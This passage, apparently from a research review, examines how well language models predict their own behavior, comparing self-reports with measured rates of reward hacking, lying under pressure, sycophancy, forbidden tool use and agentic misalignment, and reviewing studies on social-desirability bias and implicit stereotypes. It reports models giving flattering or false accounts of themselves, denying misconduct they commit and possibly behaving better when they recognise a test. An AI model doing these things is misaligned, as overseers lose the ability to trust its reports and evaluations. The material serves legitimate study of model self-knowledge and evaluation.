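When models were given only a description, their answers about themselves were close to useless for ranking situations by how likely they were to trigger the behavior. This was partly because many answers didn't vary and so scored zero. On PropensityBench, for example, every model said it would not use a forbidden tool in any situation. Asking which of two situations was more likely to trigger the behavior worked better, with a correlation of 0.22, for reasons the next section examines.

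Giving a model its own measured rates in other situations raised the correlation to 0.19. A model with private knowledge of itself should be able to use this record better than any other model could. But Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record and told which model the record described, reached 0.28. The paired difference was 0.10 in Sonnet 4's favor, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.19.

Sonnet 4 might be a better forecaster than some of the models it was compared with. Blandfort and Pawar controlled for this by having each of the six small models make predictions from the records of all six. Predictions averaged 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another model's. Telling a model that the record was its own made no difference either.

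Showing models the exact test items gave the best self-predictions, at 0.24, but this was still less than a third of what the noise ceilings allowed. The improvement came from the items themselves, because in a separate check on the small models, explaining how the test worked without showing items did not improve on the bare description. Showing the items reduced the average gap between self-predictions and the measured rate only slightly, from 25 percentage points with a description to 23.

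The same items worked at least as well when the question was about AI agents in general. Asking a model about itself scored 0.03 lower on average (interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any advantage from doing so is likely to be very small.

The 0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because it comes from averaging several models' predictions, which removes some of the errors each makes separately. The cross-model mean, at 0.53, has a larger advantage because it uses measured behavior. Neither result shows that any single outsider can predict a model's behavior better than the model itself can.

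Blandfort and Pawar also tried observing the model instead of asking it. They had another model write practice scenarios from the description of each situation, then measured how the tested model behaved in them. This took far more resources than asking and reached only 0.14 on average. On agentic misalignment, however, it reached 0.56, the best result of any method, compared with 0.19 for self-reports from a description.

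### Whose behavior the answers fit

A more direct test compares how well a model's answers match its own behavior with how well they match other models' behavior. When models were shown the exact test items, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior, a self-advantage of only 0.02. Averaging can't explain this small difference, because the test compares one set of answers with one model's behavior at a time, unlike the averaged answers above. *AGENTHABIT* found a similarly small difference with questionnaires about working habits.

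The results vary by evaluation. The table covers predictions made from the exact test items. It lists evaluations from the smallest model-specific share to the largest where Blandfort and Pawar give a figure.

| Evaluation | Model about itself | Generic-agent question | Other models about themselves | Cross-model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Reward hacking | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
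| PropensityBench | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Airline handoff | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| DiscrimEval | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Airline policy | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| Sycophancy | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| MASK | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Agentic misalignment | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The airline tests are the most interesting exception. Models differ a good deal in how they behave on these tests, and asking a model about itself predicted its behavior better than asking it about a generic agent, by 0.20 on both tests. But other models' answers about themselves predicted its behavior about as well on handoffs and better on policy violations. First-person questions may have produced more useful answers without drawing on self-knowledge. With seven situations per model, the difference could also be due to chance.

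Blandfort and Pawar did find one sign that predictions carried information from the model making them. In a preliminary test on exam accuracy, they showed each small model the exact questions and asked it to predict the scores of a model they named. Models' predictions about themselves correlated at 0.41 with their own scores, while their predictions about other models correlated at 0.21 with those models' scores. However, the predictions about other models correlated more strongly with the predicting model's own scores (0.28), so the higher correlation for self-predictions may not reflect self-knowledge.

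A likely explanation is that reading a question sets off some of the processing the model would use to answer it. A question that confuses the model then seems hard whether the model is making a prediction about itself or about others. That difficulty is information about the model, but the model doesn't seem to identify it as information about itself. This also helps explain why the generic-agent question can work so well, since a model may draw on its own reactions when it estimates what AI agents in general would do.

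### The signal left after shared knowledge

A self-prediction might be weak overall and still contain something that other models' behavior does not reveal. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together after removing what each shares with a third:

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

Here x is the model's prediction, y is its behavior and z is the cross-model mean. On sycophancy, predictions correlated with behavior at 0.37 on average, and behavior correlated with the cross-model mean at 0.67. If predictions correlated with that mean at 0.35 (an invented figure), the partial correlation between predictions and behavior would be about 0.19. About half of the original correlation would then reflect a shared sense of which subjects tend to elicit sycophancy.

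Self-reports based on a bare description added nothing reliable, with an average partial correlation of 0.04 (interval −0.06 to 0.14). Predictions based on the exact items had an average partial correlation of 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20). The correlation was strongest for sycophancy, at 0.21 (0.06 to 0.35), and was 0.15 for DiscrimEval. Blandfort and Pawar had predicted the DiscrimEval result but not the sycophancy result.

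This is the study's best evidence for self-knowledge, but a model could also get this result by reading the items carefully and picking up a detail that matters to assistants in general but that this pool's average doesn't capture. To check, Blandfort and Pawar subtracted each small model's answer about a generic agent from its answer about itself. If the self-question adds self-knowledge, the difference should be larger where the model's behavior rises further above the cross-model mean. Across four versions of the questions, the correlation was near zero, ranging from −0.03 to 0.05.

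The extra signal also had little practical use. Combining self-predictions with the cross-model mean usually did no better than using whichever of the two was stronger for that evaluation. DiscrimEval was the main exception.

### Self-assessments that point the wrong way

Some models described their own sycophancy systematically backwards, rating themselves as firm in the subjects where they gave in most. These answers are still informative, because someone who knows about the error can reverse them.

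Blandfort and Pawar tested this on the tuning situations. They used some of the situations to learn whether each model's answers were in the right direction, then applied the same correction to the others. When models chose which of two sets of sycophancy items would make them give in more, the correction raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.35.

The correction didn't improve self-reports in general. Plain self-reports about sycophancy stayed near zero, and predictions from the exact items fell from 0.36 to 0.29 because the correction sometimes reversed answers that had been right. Answers to the generic-agent question about sycophancy improved slightly, from 0.13 to 0.18, so the inversion may not be specific to how models describe themselves. A user can't make use of the inversion without first testing the model, because the answer alone doesn't show whether it is backwards.

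### Larger models and reasoning

Blandfort and Pawar found that frontier models' self-reports matched their behavior only slightly better than smaller models' did. When models reported from a description, the correlation between self-report and behavior was 0.02 higher for frontier models. When they saw the exact items, it averaged 0.36 for frontier models and 0.32 for smaller ones. The comparison covered only capability, sycophancy, reward hacking and DiscrimEval, because several frontier models almost never misbehaved on the agentic tests.

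The interval around the 0.02 difference runs from −0.12 to +0.17. Blandfort and Pawar had decided in advance to treat an advantage as negligible only if the data ruled out anything above 0.05, so the study did not detect an improvement but could not rule one out either. Across all twelve entries, self-reports tended to be more accurate for models that scored higher on the exam questions (r = 0.48, p ≈ 0.12), which could be chance or a trend that a larger study would confirm. The frontier group is also small, with only three underlying models behind its six entries.

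There is better evidence that whatever frontier models gained was not specific to themselves. Their predictions from the exact items fit smaller models' behavior about as well as their own. After removing the cross-model mean, their partial correlation was also no higher than that of smaller models (0.08 without reasoning and 0.11 with it, compared with 0.13).

Reasoning had a similar effect. On evaluations that Blandfort and Pawar could score with reasoning on and off, turning it on changed the accuracy of self-predictions from the exact items by −0.03 for Claude Sonnet 5, +0.06 for GPT-5.5 and +0.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Accuracy on the generic-agent question changed by −0.05, +0.26 and +0.28, respectively, so the two models that improved at predicting themselves improved even more at predicting AI agents in general.

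### Where the evidence is weakest

The estimates depend on which models are in the pool. A model's behavior will look less distinctive if the pool contains close relatives than if the other models are all unusual. Blandfort and Pawar never used one reasoning setting of a model to predict the other, but they kept different models from the same developer, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro. They also calculated their intervals as if each combination of model and evaluation were an independent observation. Two settings of the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

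Floor effects are a different problem. Nine of the 15 dropped combinations had no misbehavior in any held-out situation, and eight of those nine came from frontier entries. A correlation can't score these cases. GPT-5.5 answered that it would never use a forbidden tool on PropensityBench, and it never did in the held-out tasks. Llama 4 Maverick gave the same answer, but it was false. GPT-5.5 gets no credit for its true answer, though that answer wouldn't help anyone tell the two models apart.

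Models may also recognize that they are being tested. PropensityBench and the airline tasks offer obvious opportunities to break the rules, and a model that notices this may behave better than it would in ordinary use. None of Blandfort and Pawar's controls can detect whether this happens. If it does, the tests could make an accurate self-report look too pessimistic or a false denial look accurate.

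Poor predictions on PropensityBench and the airline tests may reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long conversation, because the "exact items" shown to models included only the opening of each task. That explanation doesn't apply to agentic misalignment, where models saw the full instructions and emails and still put their chance of misconduct close to zero. It also doesn't apply to the five evaluations without long tasks. On those, the generic-agent question matched or beat the self-question in every case except capability, where it was 0.03 behind.

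Blandfort and Pawar predicted thirteen outcomes in writing. Nine came out as expected, one partly did and three did not. One failed prediction was about the limit on frontier models' improvement. Another was about practice scenarios. Showing a model the exact items it had written had helped during tuning but made no difference on the held-out situations. The third, which matters most for self-knowledge, was about the self-advantage, which had been 0.21 on PropensityBench and 0.17 on capability during tuning but was −0.11 and 0.03 on the held-out situations. This apparent self-knowledge disappeared on retesting, which is a reason for caution about the other small positive results, including the one on sycophancy.

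### Evidence for self-prediction on single prompts

Unlike some other studies, *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves. Models had to predict features of their own next response, such as its fifth word, without reasoning first. In another task, they predicted which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after thinking it through. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

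These findings are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's because the questions differ. To predict the fifth word of its response, a model reads the same prompt it would respond to, and its processing of that prompt may already contain information about the response. A model has no such prompt to read when it predicts a rate over many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar found the same difference when they trained four models to predict single responses. The models became much more accurate at that task but hardly any better at predicting their rates.

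The dilemma task is also less conclusive than it appears. Naphade and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were closer to its actual reasoned choices than its immediate choices were. But asking a model what it would decide after reflection may prompt a more careful answer, and this comparison didn't include another model making the same predictions.

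Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) also asked about specific prompts in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, but got less encouraging results. They tested 18 models on nine kinds of question, such as whether a given edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. To separate knowledge from easy guessing, they compared each model's predictions with a simple rule that always predicted the most common or average outcome for that model. For example, if edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time without any knowledge of particular cases.

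Models beat this rule, but by limited margins, and the strongest models did not consistently do best. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a school math problem correctly and said that adding a short misleading statement would not change their answer. When Zeng and colleagues added the statement, GPT-5.5 switched to a wrong answer in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its code for one task would use certain built-in functions, but only one of five attempts used any of them.

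General knowledge of language models would also help a model beat the rule, so beating it doesn't require self-knowledge either. Zeng and colleagues tested this with small open models they had trained on questions of this kind. A Qwen model predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did, although self-prediction did have an advantage when they paired Qwen3 8B with GPT-OSS 20B. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a stricter version of the comparison, training two small models on identical evidence about one of them. The model learning about itself did no better than the other.

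### Descriptions as instructions, and newer models

If a model's self-description captures what is particular to it, another model following that description should act more like the first. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) tried this with ten models from nine labs. Each model wrote descriptions of itself. Other models then received these as standing instructions and answered 110 two-option questions, such as whether a headline should use a memorable rounded figure or the exact, awkward one.

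Babu and colleagues scored the similarity of two models' choices from 0 to 1. Two runs of the same model scored 0.979, and different models scored 0.892 on average. When one model first read a 500-word self-description written by the other, their choices became slightly less similar, scoring 0.875. Descriptions of other lengths did no better.

The readers could follow instructions, since similarity rose to about 0.96 when Babu and colleagues gave them a list of the author's actual answers. The researchers also assigned some models explicit preferences and had them describe themselves while following those preferences. These descriptions transferred the assigned preferences almost as well as the original instructions did. A model could therefore describe a character well enough for another model to adopt it, at least when the first model had a written specification of that character.

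Six of the models, in two groups of three, also wrote descriptions from lists of recorded choices. In the first group, readers' similarity to the model described was 0.747 when a model had summarized its own choices and 0.739 when it had summarized another model's, which is little difference. This matches Blandfort and Pawar's finding that a behavioral record is no more useful to the model it describes than to another reader. The failure to transfer does not prove that the descriptions were wrong, because a self-description can be true but too vague to determine 110 specific choices.

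Early results from models released since then concern identity and ability more than habits. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that normally tells them. The models identified their family but not their version or tier, such as the small Haiku or the larger Opus. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on an index of general capability, though their actual capabilities differ greatly.

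Variengien then let models search the web and test themselves by writing code. The models barely revised their estimates, and most of the changes came from inferring from the recency of their training data that they must be a newer model. Variengien suggests that models' descriptions of themselves may come more from text about earlier models than from their own behavior. These were quick experiments, and a model could predict its own habits correctly even if it can't identify which model it is. But if a model mistakes itself for a predecessor, its predictions may describe that predecessor's behavior better than its own.

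## How wording changes the answer, and why answers are generic

Asking a model about itself predicts behavior about as well as asking it about capable AI agents in general, but the model states different rates. For behaviors where a high rate is harmful, Blandfort and Pawar found that the stated rate was 15 percentage points lower on average (interval 11 to 19) when the question named the model instead of AI agents in general and only described the situation. When they showed the exact test items, the difference was 9 points (7 to 12). They added this analysis after seeing the final results, so it was not among the predictions they had committed to in writing.

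### The first-person shift

The table gives the results in percentage points. The two error columns show the average predicted rate minus the measured rate when the question only described the situation. Rounding accounts for small mismatches.

| Evaluation | Error, asked about itself | Error, asked about AI agents | Effect of naming the model | Same effect with exact items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
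| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 | −5 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 | −17 | −15 |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | −34 | −19 | −14 | −13 |
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 | −13 | −8 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 | −6 | −11 |
| Airline policy | −12 | −5 | −6 | −8 |
| Airline handoff | −38 | −11 | −27 | −5 |
| DiscrimEval | −2 | −5 | +3 | 0 |
| Capability | −8 | −15 | +7 | +2 |

When a question is about the model itself, its answer shifts toward the one that would look better. The model does not simply give smaller numbers, because its stated capability rose by 7 points when it was given a description and by 2 when it was given the exact items. Naming the model made almost no difference on DiscrimEval, where the score is a gap between demographic groups and neither direction is flattering.

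This account fits airline handoffs less well. Naming the model lowered the stated rate of handoffs by 27 points, but passing a stubborn customer to a human agent is hardly misconduct, and Blandfort and Pawar did not count it among the six harmful behaviors. Models may treat a handoff as a failure to do the job, but nobody tested that.

A model's answer about itself can be more flattering than its answer about AI agents in general and still be more accurate. On reward hacking, models' answers about themselves were 2 points too low on average, while their answers about AI agents were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, asking about AI agents in general instead of the model itself reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7, but individual estimates were no closer to the measured rates, with a mean absolute error of 27 points rather than 25.

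### A policy or a frequency

Besides having a different subject, the original generic question had an extra preamble and asked about 100 AI agents in one situation, whereas the self-report question asked about 100 situations. Blandfort and Pawar gave the six smaller models versions that changed one feature at a time. Changing only the subject of the final question from the model itself to AI agents raised the correlation with behavior from 0.11 to 0.19, about the same as the full generic version (0.18). When they also rewrote the description to remove every "you" before the final question, the correlation was about the same for either subject (0.07 for the model itself and 0.06 for AI agents).

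Models still gave different kinds of answers about themselves than about AI agents. With the original description, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly 0, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents. With the rewritten description, the figures were 75% and 54%. This may be because, on the items where answers changed most, models tended to answer "would you" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and the generic question with an estimate of frequency. One model, answering about AI agents, reasoned that a typical assistant gives heavy weight to a user's confidence and predicted that it would give in 100% of the time.

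The low numbers may come partly from models treating a question about how often they do something as a question about their policy. They then answer 0%, though anyone can hold a policy and sometimes break it. This explanation is hard to tell apart from self-flattery in these data, because the policies that models state nearly always make them look good.

Models also rank situations differently when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents, so the generic answer is not just the self-report with 15 points added. When models saw the exact items, the two sets of predictions correlated at only 0.43 across situations, although their accuracy was similar.

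### Asking which of two situations is worse

In its extreme form, the first-person shift becomes denial, in which a model answers 0% for every situation, as every model did on PropensityBench.

Paired comparison avoids the problem because the model doesn't have to give a rate. Blandfort and Pawar showed a model two situations and asked in which it would be more likely to take a given action, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. The situations that the model picks more often over many pairings rank higher. The question already assumes that the model might take the action in some situations, so either answer is only a small admission.

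This format reached an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.04 for a direct question. The gain was clear where direct answers had collapsed or nearly collapsed, with correlations of 0.21 against 0 on PropensityBench, 0.20 against 0.03 on sycophancy, and 0.35 against 0.08 on MASK.

Avoiding denial probably explains only part of paired comparison's advantage. Asking a model how often it answers exam questions correctly involves no accusation, yet paired comparison also did better on capability (0.29 against 0.06). Comparing two subjects may be easier than estimating a percentage for one, although the advantage on capability was small in the tuning situations (0.24 against 0.19). A forced choice also produces some ordering almost automatically, whereas a model that gives the same answer every time is scored zero. When the exact items were shown, paired comparison had no advantage over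 asking for rates (0.22 against 0.24).

The recovered signal was not specific to the model either. Models' paired choices fit other models' behavior about as well as their own.

### The list experiment and other ways to lower the stakes

Survey researchers use list experiments to estimate behavior that people may not want to admit. One version of the question lists several harmless behaviors and asks only how many apply. A second version adds the sensitive behavior to the same list. The difference between the average answers estimates how common the sensitive behavior is:

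estimated rate = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

Suppose the average count is 2.0 without the sensitive statement and 2.3 with it. The estimated rate is then 30%, but you can't tell from a single answer of "2" or "3" which statements applied.

Blandfort and Pawar ran this on the six smaller models and four evaluations (sycophancy, reward hacking, airline policy and PropensityBench), with 100 runs per situation. The resulting rates had a correlation of 0.00 with behavior (interval −0.09 to +0.10). If models could rank their weak spots accurately and withheld that ranking only when an answer would expose them, these rates should have correlated with behavior. The result rules out all but a weak effect of this kind.

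Asking a model only how many items on a list apply to it does not rule out withholding. This format protects human respondents because they know the interviewer can't see which items they counted. A model trained to deny a behavior may leave that behavior out of the count as readily as it denies it when asked directly.

Other techniques from survey research did little better. Models kept denying their biases when questions promised anonymity or were framed in the third person. A randomized-response question offers an escape answer so that no single reply is incriminating. This method produced a correlation of 0.47 on sycophancy for one model, after a correction for answers that pointed the wrong way. That correlation came from how often the model chose the escape answer, not from franker admissions.

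Asking in slang helped with only one model. When Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the PropensityBench question in slang and added that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick gave nonzero rates for 9 of 23 situations, and its answers correlated with its behavior at 0.47. The other models they tried either flatly denied the behavior or gave answers that were noise. In general, prompts that pushed models toward nonzero answers made the rankings worse, so a model that admits to more is not necessarily describing itself more accurately.

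Some models admitted to reward hacking less when the question described it more explicitly. They gave varied answers when the description was abstract. When the question specified that the behavior meant picking a wrong answer for points, the average rate at which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted it would do this fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. Both models appear to have used the extra information about the test only to deny the behavior.

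### Socially desirable answers

Researchers had seen a similar effect in personality questionnaires. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many items appeared in one prompt. As the number rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's answers became more extraverted, conscientious, open and agreeable, and less neurotic. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, a very large effect.

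The models probably shifted their answers because they recognized the test. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey more than 90% of the time, and telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as showing it five items together. Rewriting all the items in negated form roughly halved the shift, so part of it came from their wording. Salecha and colleagues did not measure behavior, so they could not say which answers were closer to the truth.

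Later work suggests that rating scales leave room for such shifts. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) assigned 50 invented personalities to each of nine models and told the models to answer either honestly or in a way that made the best possible impression. On a rating scale, the second instruction moved scores strongly toward the desirable end. The shift was much smaller when models had to compare two statements of nearly equal desirability, and the scores still largely reflected the assigned personalities. This format resembles paired comparison in that neither option is obviously more flattering. But the models were playing characters and faking on request, so the study measures how much embellishment each format permits, not how much models embellish unprompted.

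The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that Ye and colleagues found models avoided endorsing less desirable values, such as hedonism, in direct self-reports but revealed them when prompted indirectly. Contreras put every item in a new conversation, and self-reports still barely tracked observers' ratings, so crowding many items into one prompt can't fully explain the mismatch.

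### Altruism claimed and shown

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, December 2025) compared 24 models' descriptions of their altruism with their choices. The models rated themselves on 15 statements, then chose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 scenarios, such as keeping $100 or donating all of it. Overall, they scored 77.5% for altruism in their self-ratings and 65.6% in their choices. Eighteen of them rated themselves at least 5 points above their choices. Grok 4 Fast had the widest gap, with a self-rating of 89% against 56% in its choices, while Llama 3.1 8B underrated itself, at 45% against 62%.

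The 12-point gap is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks, because the two percentages measure different things. The 77.5% is the models' average self-rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, which Andric converted with (5.65 − 1) / 6 = 0.775, and not a prediction of how often they would choose generously. The behavioral figure also depends on the choice of scenarios. In a pilot that included a balanced option, every model chose it every time. In the final version, models were advising a friend, so a model that recommended waiting for help rather than swimming out to a drowning stranger was scored as selfish.

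The correlation between self-ratings and choices, which doesn't require the two to share a scale, was 0.36. The interval (−0.04 to 0.66) is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. The study did not ask about AI agents in general, so it can't show whether the high self-ratings were a first-person effect.

### Two question formats, two orders

Wording can also change which models appear to show a tendency more strongly. Contreras's questionnaire covered the same tendencies with both statements and scenarios, but the two formats ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders (mean r = −0.067).

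If one format made every model describe itself 10 points more favorably, the models' order would stay the same, so flattery alone would not produce this result. Contreras suggests that the formats set off different processes, and that rating prompts may bring out a "survey-taking" persona absent from ordinary conversation. A simpler factor is that each tendency had only five scenarios, so a model's rank depended heavily on those particular cases. Contreras compared only the statement ratings with observed behavior, so it is unknown whether the scenario answers were more accurate.

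### A theory of AI assistants learned from text

Models' answers about their own biases and quirks fit AI assistants in general roughly as well as they fit the model answering, and first-person wording makes the answers more favorable. Any explanation has to account for both findings.

Blandfort and Pawar attribute the first finding to a shared picture of AI assistants that models learn in pretraining. If so, models should agree with one another even where they are wrong about themselves. On DiscrimEval, the smaller models' self-reports correlated at 0.74 with each other and at 0.35 with the reporting model's own behavior. On capability, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.12. On PropensityBench, a given model's self-report was 32 points too low, and the average of the other models' self-reports was also 32 points too low for that model.

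The explanation fits the generic answers well, but it doesn't predict the first-person shift, because a model that used one theory of AI assistants to answer both questions should give the same number both times.

### A self-presentation instilled by post-training

Models learn how to talk about themselves during post-training, which could explain why their self-descriptions lean favorable. Contreras proposes that this training shapes what models say about themselves without making their behavior match. He suggests, for example, that developers emphasize caution more than length, so models call themselves careful regardless of how careful they are.

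The most direct evidence that post-training changes how models describe themselves comes from Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*. They gave a 48-item questionnaire to 206 open models, including 67 pairs of the same model before and after post-training. Half the items concern warmth, absorption and meaning, and the other half concern distress, loss of control, personal flaws and risky ambitions. Each model answered once as itself and once as a typical person.

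Plisiecki and colleagues theorize that post-training does two separate things. It adds a warm inner life that the model is allowed to describe, and it limits first-person claims of having experiences that developers regard as unsafe. Warmth scores rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rose for all eleven developers. The restriction was more selective. Distress scores barely changed on average (+0.04), but after post-training, larger models tended to claim less distress than smaller ones (r = −0.42). This pattern was absent before post-training (r = +0.11). The researchers had not predicted the link with size, and they want to see it replicated on new models.

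Models that denied distress when answering as themselves could still express it when answering as a simulated person. In an earlier round with 41 models, the quarter of models with the lowest distress scores endorsed the distress items at 0.19 as themselves and 0.47 as a simulated person, compared with 0.54 and 0.58 for the highest quarter. In one open Qwen model, a single round of post-training lowered the distress score from 0.47 to 0.08 and opened a gap of 0.37 between its answers as a simulated person and as itself.

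This resembles the difference between "would you" and "would an AI agent", but the questionnaire is about feelings and flaws, and the other subject was a human rather than an AI agent. Plisiecki and colleagues did not measure behavior, and they leave open whether the restriction changes what models do or only what they say. They also had to question the two models in each pair differently, because models without post-training can't follow a chat format. The rise in warmth therefore reflects the combined effect of post-training and the change of format.

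Before post-training, models already endorsed distress items slightly more for a simulated person than for themselves, by 0.09 on average. Post-training seems to have made this asymmetry more consistent.

Some answers also don't fit the idea that models describe themselves favorably. The agents in Song and colleagues' study underrated how consistently they keep to a user's requirements, although they also claimed to admit mistakes far more often than they did, as the idea would predict.

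Blandfort and Pawar asked each of the six smaller models the PropensityBench self-report questions about all six by name, and every model gave the same denial for every name. Their answers varied only when the question was about AI agents in general. This makes it less clear that the models are protecting themselves in particular. The questions about named models kept the first-person form, so the denials may depend more on the wording, or on an accusation against any identifiable assistant, than on a model's sense of which one it is.

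### Withheld knowledge

Models clearly withhold some information about their own tendencies. On PropensityBench, models answered with all zeros when asked about themselves, but their answers about AI agents in general correlated at 0.26 with their behavior, so they had relevant information that the first-person question did not bring out. Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning off refused to answer one PropensityBench question that it answered with reasoning on.

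But the models seem to have held back general knowledge rather than self-knowledge. The list experiment produced no ranking, and the difference between a model's two answers did not correspond to what was unusual about its behavior. These results are evidence against the idea that models have accurate self-knowledge and conceal it only when an admission would have bad consequences. They don't rule out that a model misreports itself the same way under every wording. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their methods can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

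### A rate that no single computation contains

Blandfort and Pawar propose that no single run of the network represents a rate over many conversations. If they are right, a model asked for its rate would have no internal record of it to report, which would explain why it lacks this self-knowledge.

This mechanism would also explain why training models to predict single responses hardly improved their self-reported rates. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single responses to new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reported rates and its behavior rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar present the mechanism as a hypothesis and did not examine any model's internals to check it.

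It also does not explain the favorable tilt, since a model that does not know its own rate could just as easily guess too high. It works better combined with the learned theory, because a model that cannot observe its own rate needs another source for its answer, and the obvious one is knowledge of assistants in general.

### What the answers alone cannot separate

The results are the strongest evidence against the simple version of withholding, in which models conceal accurate self-knowledge to avoid a damaging admission. They also show that a learned theory of assistants can't fully explain the answers, because something about first-person wording changes their level. They do not settle whether the shared picture comes mainly from pretraining or post-training. Either would make models agree, since developers train their assistants toward similar ideals. Asking models the self-report and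 generic-agent questions before and after post-training would help, but all twelve entries in Blandfort and Pawar's study had already been post-trained.

A model could give the same answer whether it was making up something plausible, sincerely applying a secondhand theory or consistently misreporting. Blandfort and Pawar suggest training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict an open model's rates from its internal activity as it answers. If the probe succeeded where the model's own answer failed, the model would have the information but not report it. An easier test would show a model all the items for one situation together, ask for an overall rate, and compare that rate with the average of its item-by-item predictions. If the overall rate were less accurate, at least part of the difficulty would be in combining many cases into one number.

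## Social prejudice, political lean and bias in judging

Social prejudice, political lean and bias in judging are among the most heavily studied tendencies of language models. The main studies measure these tendencies closely but rarely ask a model to predict its own results. They usually compare the model's behavior with something weaker than a self-report, such as its refusal to endorse a stereotype.

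### What GPT-4 rejected and what it chose

GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that when GPT-4 had to assign Ben and Julia a workshop each to lead, it tended to give Ben the one on management and Julia the one on weddings.

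GPT-4 first took standard tests of open prejudice and did well. Some questions described two unemployed people, one Black and one White, and asked which hadn't worked hard enough to keep a job. When questions like this gave too little information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. In 70 hypothetical decisions about one person at a time, it said yes almost equally often for every group, for example 89% of the time for White people and 91% for Black people.

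When a model disagrees with a stereotype, however, it is describing people rather than its own behavior. It can reject the claim that women manage badly and still give management tasks to men. That behavior contradicts a self-report only if the model also describes itself as treating men and women alike.

### The word-association test

Bai and colleagues adapted their main measure from the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Instead of timing anything, they gave a model a list of words and told it to write one of two names after each. In one version the names are Ben and Julia, and the list mixes seven words about careers with seven about home and family. The score is:

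bias = share of family words paired with Julia + share of career words paired with Ben − 1

The score runs from −1, when every pairing reverses the stereotype, to +1, when every pairing fits it. In one response to a list of school subjects, GPT-4 paired "boy" with five of seven sciences and "girl" with five of seven humanities, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another response, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of +1.

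The full study used more than 33,000 prompts, eight models and 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Averaged over the models, scores differed from zero for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, nearly always in the direction of the stereotype. Sexual orientation was an exception, as the models assigned more pleasant words to gay people. In the supplement, Bai and colleagues give average scores of 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.39 for GPT-4, but only 0.03 for the smallest Llama 2 chat model.

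GPT-4 scored 0.998 when the test used the words "black" and "white", but almost exactly 0 when it used surnames typical of each group. "Black" and "white" are also colors with good and bad associations, so the near-maximum score probably reflects more than prejudice against people.

### From associations to decisions

To test whether such associations affect decisions, Bai and colleagues wrote decision tasks with the same content. In one, GPT-4 had to write short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. A neutral model would make the stereotyped assignment half the time. The models departed from that baseline on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than in the word test. Names did matter in this task, since GPT-4 more often recommended people with Caucasian names for the higher-status jobs.

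In prompts that combined both tasks, GPT-4 decided against the marginalized group more often when its word score was higher. The published coefficients imply a 61% chance of such a decision at a word score of 0 and an 81% chance at a score of 1. But Bai and colleagues treat this link mainly as a sanity check, because they wrote the decisions to mirror the word lists. GPT-4 may also have made its decisions consistent with the pairings it had just written.

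The bias shrank when GPT-4 evaluated one person at a time. It approved of a female student studying science 91% of the time and the humanities 100% of the time, a much smaller gap than when it had to choose which student should study which subject. A model's claim that it would encourage a woman to study science could therefore be accurate when she is considered alone, even if the model favors the man when comparing the two.

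### Whether models notice their own stereotypes

Bai and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to moderate its own responses, and report that it "largely fails to detect biases" in them. According to the supplement, the moderation categories were hate, harassment, violence, self-harm and sexual content. A list that pairs "boy" with physics fits none of these categories, so the result doesn't show what GPT-4 would have said if asked about stereotypes.

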